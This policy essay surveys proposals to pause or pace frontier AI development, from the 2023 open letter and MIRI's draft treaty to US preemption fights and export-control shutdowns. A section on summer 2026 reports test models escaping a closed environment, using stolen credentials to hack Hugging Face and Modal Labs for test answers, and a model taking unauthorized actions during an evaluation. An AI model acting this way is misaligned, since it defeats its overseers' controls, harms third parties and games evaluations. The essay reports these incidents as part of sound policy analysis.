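The first widely signed call for a halt was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

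The signers didn't define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival could not have known exactly where the limit was. They also set a minimum length for the pause but no test for ending it. No leading developer paused, and no government required one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But seven months after the letter, Joe Biden's order introduced one of its other requests, oversight of "large pools of computational capability", by requiring reports on computing clusters.

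The institute's next major appeal sought a ban with no fixed length. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on October 22 and also named Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as a signer. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signature count on Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later passed 71,000.

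The 2025 statement covers only AI that would significantly outperform all humans on nearly every cognitive task, so it would not affect today's products. That narrow scope probably helped to attract such a mixed group of signers. But a prosecutor could not enforce a ban on "superintelligence" without a way to tell, before training ends, whether a run will produce it. The statement also sets an aim but leaves the law to others, and it doesn't specify who would measure scientific consensus or public support.

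### What MIRI's draft treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with 15 articles. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that ability, the treaty's main limits apply to training compute and chips.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
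| Training with more than 10²² and up to 10²⁴ | Developer must hand over code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Connecting more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power | Allowed only in declared facilities open to inspection |

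The chip limit supports the training limits by slowing anyone who trains in secret. The largest cluster that needs no declaration is 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations in a little over a week and the banned level of 10²⁴ in about two years. Anyone using such a cluster to break the ban would have to go unnoticed for that whole time.

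These limits are severe. The ban begins at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required a report. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about six times that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much by further training.

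Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They chose a low limit because one set too high could be fatal. Other drafters' guesses differ by a factor of ten thousand. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would set the limit at 10²¹, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

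A compute limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. Their thresholds assumed the methods of August 2025. By December 2026, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce roughly what 4 × 10²⁴ operations produced in August 2025. That was the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025.

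The drafters would ban the research as well. Governments would have to punish work on methods that bring superintelligence closer or make treaty violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to track. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if they're right about the rate of progress, a treaty without this ban would eventually have to control ordinary home computers.

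### Who would run the treaty, and how it could end

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that makes decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council could tighten the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

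The council would also have to approve inspections of suspected secret sites by consensus. Washington or Beijing could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and the draft forbids parties to interfere with these, but a veto for the main suspects is a serious weakness. (How well anyone could detect cheating is a separate problem.)

Article XII goes much further than any arms control treaty in force. A party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data center, even in a country outside the treaty. Military force would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers limit that right to attacks that have begun or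 are imminent, and a training run would be hard to classify as an attack. Parties can promise not to retaliate against one another, as the draft requires, but their agreement does not remove the rights of a country that never joined.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would remain exposed to Article XII afterward, so withdrawal would not restore its freedom to build. Scher and colleagues suggest the world might lift the ban after alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had solved problems reliably for years. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global supervision. They think meeting these conditions could take decades, and the United States and China would both have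 to agree that they had been met.

The treaty's proponents acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it now, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. They also accept that the treaty would forgo benefits of advanced AI, end the United States' lead and give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse. They argue that a private race to superintelligence could give far more power to far fewer people.

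### Conditional pacing

In 2026 the leading developers began to support a weaker idea, conditional pacing. Governments and companies would start now on building the means to slow AI development, but a developer would use them only if its rivals verifiably slowed down too.

Anthropic explicitly endorsed this on June 4, less than four months after it dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally. It expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges disputes, but did not propose answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* welcomed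 the warning but thought the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

Four days later, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In the same post, they made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals and expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They argued that alignment research needs this help, but OpenAI was also working hard on the development that would make a means of slowing down necessary.

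Employees of rival companies then jointly asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", launched on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

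The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the careful wording made such a long list of names possible. People who would have rejected the 2023 letter could sign this one because it said "pacing" instead of "pause" and called for preparation rather than action.

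Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. But OpenAI also signed a July letter from AI companies defending open-weight models. The two positions are hard to combine because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can continue training it, and no pacing agreement among the big labs would stop them.

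### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in a closed environment. The models found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to Nolan. Axios reported that the models had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

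Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model initially believed its surroundings were simulated, and still believed so after seeing evidence of a live internet connection.

Both companies paused some of their training, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described on September 2.

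| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Some AI training | Training of unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks | Several weeks |
| New controls | Alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time | Scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape and alerts a human |
| Other steps | Deactivated and encrypted the research prototype | Cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters |

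Both companies also arranged for METR to review the incidents. The pauses show that a leading lab can stop some work on its own for a few weeks after a public embarrassment, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year while a competitor caught up. Each company decided for itself what to halt and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards non-profit, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

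OpenAI has promised in its safety policy that if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, it will pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face breach might have crossed that level. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July, and nobody else had the authority to decide.

### The calls of September 2026

Pressure for a joint arrangement grew in the following weeks. When it announced its pause, Anthropic wrote that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In a letter on September 3, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wrote that it should last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026).

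In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in an essay, "An Alien Mind", and wrote that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Altman called the essay important. Pachocki thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against rogue agents, so he did not call for a full stop. But he warned against letting that need become "an excuse for recklessness", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI cited the essay soon afterward, when it promised to advocate compatible international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop".

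By September 14, when the Atlantic Council published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments. These produced no binding limit, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House two weeks later did not commit any of them to slow down. In a letter to AI company heads, the office of Vermont Senator Sanders accused them of breaking their earlier promises to pause. The accusation is fair in the case of Anthropic's 2023 pledge, though the company would answer that it abandoned the pledge openly.

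### How a halt would begin and end

Anthropic's three requirements (a trigger, an end point and a judge) are a useful way to compare the proposals, most of which omit at least one.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Legal means | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Voluntary accord, or a government moratorium if companies delayed | At least six months; no test named |
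| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | A prohibition of unspecified form | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | Treaty, with national statutes | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if rivals also stop | Verified coordination between labs in several countries | Unspecified |
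| OpenAI, June 2026 | Frontier development, "when needed" | An international organization | Safety work and society catching up |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing for now | A US-backed international effort to build the tools | Not applicable |
| State lawmakers, September 2026 | The pace of frontier development | Voluntary accord | Safety progress overtaking capability |

MIRI's draft is the only one with all three parts, and it is also the least likely to win signatures soon. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more modest scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A lab whose model failed would stop the relevant work and notify the others, which would stop similar work until they had adequate safeguards. Labs would pause only after testers found a dangerous capability, and they could continue their other work. But the dangerous model would already exist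 by then. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because controlling how people use such a model would take much more intrusive measures than preventing its training.

Voluntary schemes may also violate antitrust law in the United States, because they require competitors to agree to limit what they produce. This could be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But Congress wrote that provision to expand supply for national defense, and a pact to slow AI development would fit that purpose badly. A short statute exempting safety agreements from antitrust law would protect participants more reliably.

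### Moratoria on data centers

Some governments have halted data center construction, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and electricity. Ireland's grid operator stopped taking new data center connections around Dublin because of the strain on the network. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban after residents objected to a large project. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to block large data centers until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

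Limits on new data centers are easier to enforce than a limit on training, because an inspector can see a building and a local council can refuse a permit. But they would do little to control what AI companies train, since existing data centers can keep operating and a developer refused in one county can build in the next. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let data centers stay but restrict what happens inside them.

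Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to impose one until Congress adopted safeguards covering AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. A national halt would eventually limit the compute available in the United States for training, but also for hospitals and offices using existing models, so it is a blunt way to prevent a few dangerous training runs.

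### What polls show

Americans tend to support slowing AI in polls, but the level of support depends on the question's wording. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. YouGov polls from the same period, which used different wording, found around 60% support.

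The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want no superhuman AI. "Until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because the wording leaves out the costs of waiting. The survey is decent evidence that people are uneasy about the current race, but weaker evidence that they would accept a treaty like MIRI's.

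Experts have agreed most strongly on pausing when asked about a pause with a specific trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey of 51 specialists in which 93% agreed that "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The sample is small, and respondents could have had different thresholds in mind for "sufficiently dangerous".

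## The case against a pause, and the attempt to pause state regulation instead

Opponents of a pause object for different reasons. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the gravest dangers are imaginary. Other critics take the dangers seriously but expect a pause to make them worse, or would rather work on preparing society for powerful AI. Some opponents have also pursued a moratorium that would stop American states from regulating AI.

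### Delayed benefits

A pause delays whatever good the next models would have done. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of living people count. Under many of his assumptions, though, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

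The arithmetic that favors a pause also applies to the deaths a pause would fail to prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence halved that number from its first day, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million lives, so a one-year pause would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.4 points. A 20-year ban would have to lower it by 7.5 points. The assumption that deaths would halve immediately favors opponents of a pause, because no treatment reaches everyone on the day it is discovered, but the calculation shows why a ban lasting decades needs much better evidence than a short pause.

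Advocates of a pause reply that people could keep using existing models, and that MIRI's draft treaty makes exceptions for medicine. They also count future generations, which can justify a much longer delay. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if everyone who might ever live counts equally, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

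### Chips that pile up

Sam Altman gave another reason not to wait in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought developing AGI soon would be safer, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use.

A pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capability if chip factories and researchers kept working through it. MIRI's researchers assume that each year the largest training runs normally quadruple in size, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds. At those rates, the first run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much compute, nine times as efficiently, making it equivalent to a run with 144 times the compute of the last one before the pause. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point in smaller steps and could have found problems in the weaker models first.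 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, also argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would hurt safety research, because it depends on experiments with the newest models.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by ending the pause gradually, for example by letting a cap on training compute rise fourfold each year. They could also limit chip production, though hospitals and offices need chips to run the models they already have. A model that powerful would have existed by the same date without the pause, so the pause would at least have given the world two years to prepare. The value of those years depends on how far researchers can get with today's models, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face would give a safety team enough to study for some time.

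The overhang argument also implies that every new data center adds to the jump in capabilities that would follow a later pause. Anyone who expects to need a pause therefore has a reason to want it early rather than hold it in reserve.

### Less careful developers

If careful companies stop, others may take the lead. The administration is mostly concerned about China. Anthropic made the same argument about competitors in general when it dropped its promise to hold back alone. Belrose expected some work to continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

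Advocates of a collective halt accept this, but they distrust the argument because AI companies have used it so often. Elon Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared Google would be careless with advanced AI. Several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021 to give safety more weight. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company founded with safety in mind gave the others another competitor to outpace. The argument can justify racing at almost any level of danger, as long as somebody else seems worse. It may still be true in a particular case, and a halt that bound only the companies willing to obey it could easily do more harm than good.

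### Power over everyone else

To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know who owns large numbers of chips and how the owners use them. Opponents doubt that officials would use this monitoring power only for safety, and suspect that the biggest companies would help write the rules. Vance warned in Paris that incumbents who ask for safety regulation may be protecting themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear.

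Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping powerful AI in a few approved hands makes society more fragile, because so much then depends on those few that one stolen model or bad decision could affect everybody.

MIRI's reply, that a private race would concentrate power even more, holds only if someone can win the race decisively. The objection is also weaker against a six-month halt at a handful of companies, which would need little surveillance, than against a ban lasting decades, which would need more each year as training methods improved.

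### Resilience instead of a halt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

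On this view, a halt to training targets the wrong stage. A bank that patches its software quickly is safer from hackers, no matter which model they use or who trained it. As a small example, Hugging Face contained the July break-in before OpenAI had traced it.

However, resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it. That is possible with hacking, fraud and perhaps many biological threats, but not with an AI system that permanently took control, which is the case pause advocates fear most. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely that case is.

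The two approaches are also less opposed than they seem in the debate, because defenses take time to build. The early access in Trump's June order, for example, is a resilience measure that works by delaying public release.

### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

Republicans in Congress tried to pause state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary criminal law, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. It would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

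Supporters had attached the ban to a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules require every provision in a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz made compliance with the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

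Despite the size of that defeat, Republicans began circulating similar language again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the yearly defense bill. In a letter to the leaders of both chambers, the signers strongly opposed reviving a "sweeping moratorium" this way (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress passed the defense bill without it.

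### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump then acted alone by issuing an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It presents American leadership in AI as a source of security and "dominance across many domains". The order puts pressure on states in four ways.

- *Lawsuits.* The Attorney General had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing except contest states' AI laws in court.
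- *Money.* States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband program, namely the funds left over after a state has paid for its new connections. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- *Federal agencies.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for ways in which existing federal law might override state rules.
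- *Legislation.* The president's advisers were to draft a national standard for Congress to pass.

According to *Executive Order 14365*, a guide by the law firm Taft, the order does not overturn any existing or proposed state AI law. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". His article is quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

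### Why an order cannot displace state law

Article VI of the US Constitution places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but does not mention executive orders. An executive order can override a state law only by using a power that one of those three sources gives the president. The December order opens by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, without naming a statute.

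The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners. The Court held that he couldn't, because the treaties involved did not bind state courts by themselves and Congress had not passed a statute to implement them. Trump would have had less legal support for an order striking down a state's rules on hiring software, since Bush could at least cite an international obligation.

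The Senate's 99-to-one vote could also count against the president. In the steel seizure case, the Court noted that Congress had considered giving the president the power to seize property in 1947 and decided against it. A state's lawyers could cite the 2025 vote in the same way, though one chamber's refusal to pass a ban is weaker evidence than a statute.

The order's other routes also have weaknesses. A federal agency can override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it that power. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement saying that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". But a policy statement isn't a regulation, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration when it merely declared that its drug labels overrode state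 law. EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law at all.

Justice Department lawyers can also argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating business beyond its borders. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. Congress can attach conditions to the broadband grants, but a president who adds conditions Congress never authorized risks a lawsuit.

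### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the administration's main target. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The administration said this could force models to give false answers to produce equal results. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case that month. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department could have made that argument without the December order.

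No court ever ruled on Colorado's original AI act. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the FTC was still using the old act as its example in July, after Colorado had repealed it.

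Minnesota did not back down when xAI sued again, this time over the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company. The judge refused to block the ban while the case continued. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling was only preliminary, and the law was unusually sympathetic. A challenge to a state's rules for frontier developers would be a fairer test of the task force.

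### The bills in Congress

A statute could override state AI laws, which the order can't do. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. Around that time, Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, released a draft of her own bill, the Trump America AI Act. It would limit state regulation of AI development but keep some state powers to protect consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

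The most serious attempt to preempt state AI laws came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that a preemption bill was needed. Their bill has changed a good deal since June.

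| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Stop states enforcing almost all AI laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Override some AI laws for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting | Similar, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
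| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline of November 2026 | Override only laws that protect people less than the federal act does | Similar |

The June draft would have based its main duties on state laws, with the aim of turning the leading ones into nationwide standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI still opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State leaders feared losing the power to respond to AI's worst effects, Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any strict requirements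 on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). LawAI's commentary praised the framework but concluded that the bill would do more harm than good with the preemption clause as written.

Three representatives from each party introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill would still let states regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

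In some respects, the federal act would be tougher than what it replaced. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while a 30-day violation of the federal act could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal act. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel. The act would bar "new substantive obligations", but a court might read that as sparing laws states had already passed, although the sponsors plainly mean to displace them.

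House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats control.

On November 19, Trahan outlined the "floor preemption" she wants there, which would keep stricter state laws and displace weaker ones. Suppose the federal act required developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while one state allowed 15 days and another required a report within 24 hours. The July version would displace both state rules, but a floor would keep the 24-hour rule. If a state required more frequent audits that covered fewer risks, someone would have to decide whether its law was "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast lists this among the open questions.

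As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws in general, and neither the FTC's theory nor the task force has produced a court ruling that does. Each state AI law therefore remains enforceable unless a court blocks it. That may not change soon. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will produce light rules. It could just as well produce no bill, which would leave the states in charge. A bill that set only minimum standards would deny companies the single rulebook they want, and one that barred stricter state rules would probably lose the Democrats whose votes it needs.

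### Do fifty sets of rules do harm?

The December order describes state regulation as a patchwork of 50 regimes that is hardest on start-ups, which can't afford a lawyer for each one. This complaint has some merit. In 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in every state, and 38 states passed about a hundred measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. States define "AI" and "developer" differently. Companies spent two years preparing for a Colorado law that the legislature first postponed and then replaced. A large state such as California can also end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators, because a developer will rarely build a separate model for one state.

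Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Critics of the June draft also complained that it would replace the states' minimum requirements with a federal maximum, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States can also learn from one another, and Congress can learn from them. DLA Piper notes that the June draft borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, and that of the three states only Illinois required outside audits. Congress would have had less to borrow if the ten-year ban had passed. Even Colorado's reversal can count in the states' favor, since legislators fixed a law they disliked before it took effect.

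Companies already deal with a similar patchwork of state laws on notifying customers about stolen data. Every state has one, starting with California's, which took effect in 2003, and Congress has never passed a general law to replace them. Large companies mostly follow the strictest rule everywhere, which costs money but works as long as the rules differ only in strictness. It would fail if one state required what another prohibited, and critics of the patchwork have few examples of that in AI so far.

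The cost also depends on which laws are involved. The frontier safety statutes that the FRONTIER Act would displace apply mainly to a few very large developers, which can easily afford lawyers. Start-ups are more likely to face state rules on hiring software, chatbots or automated decisions about customers. The act would leave most of those state rules in place, so it would do little for the small companies that the December order was meant to protect.

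## What powers governments already have to stop an AI system

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to force Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline within hours. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, so the episode is good evidence of how much officials can do with older powers. But the legal basis was questionable, nobody outside the government knew the criteria, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. Other governments have their own powers to halt an AI system, and most of those also work best on products already in use.

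### The order against Anthropic

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says it ordered the company to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again two weeks later and lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

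Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, while a regulation can take months of drafting and public comment. Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter arrived ten days after Trump's June order, whose clause disclaiming mandatory licensing did not prevent Commerce from requiring a license.

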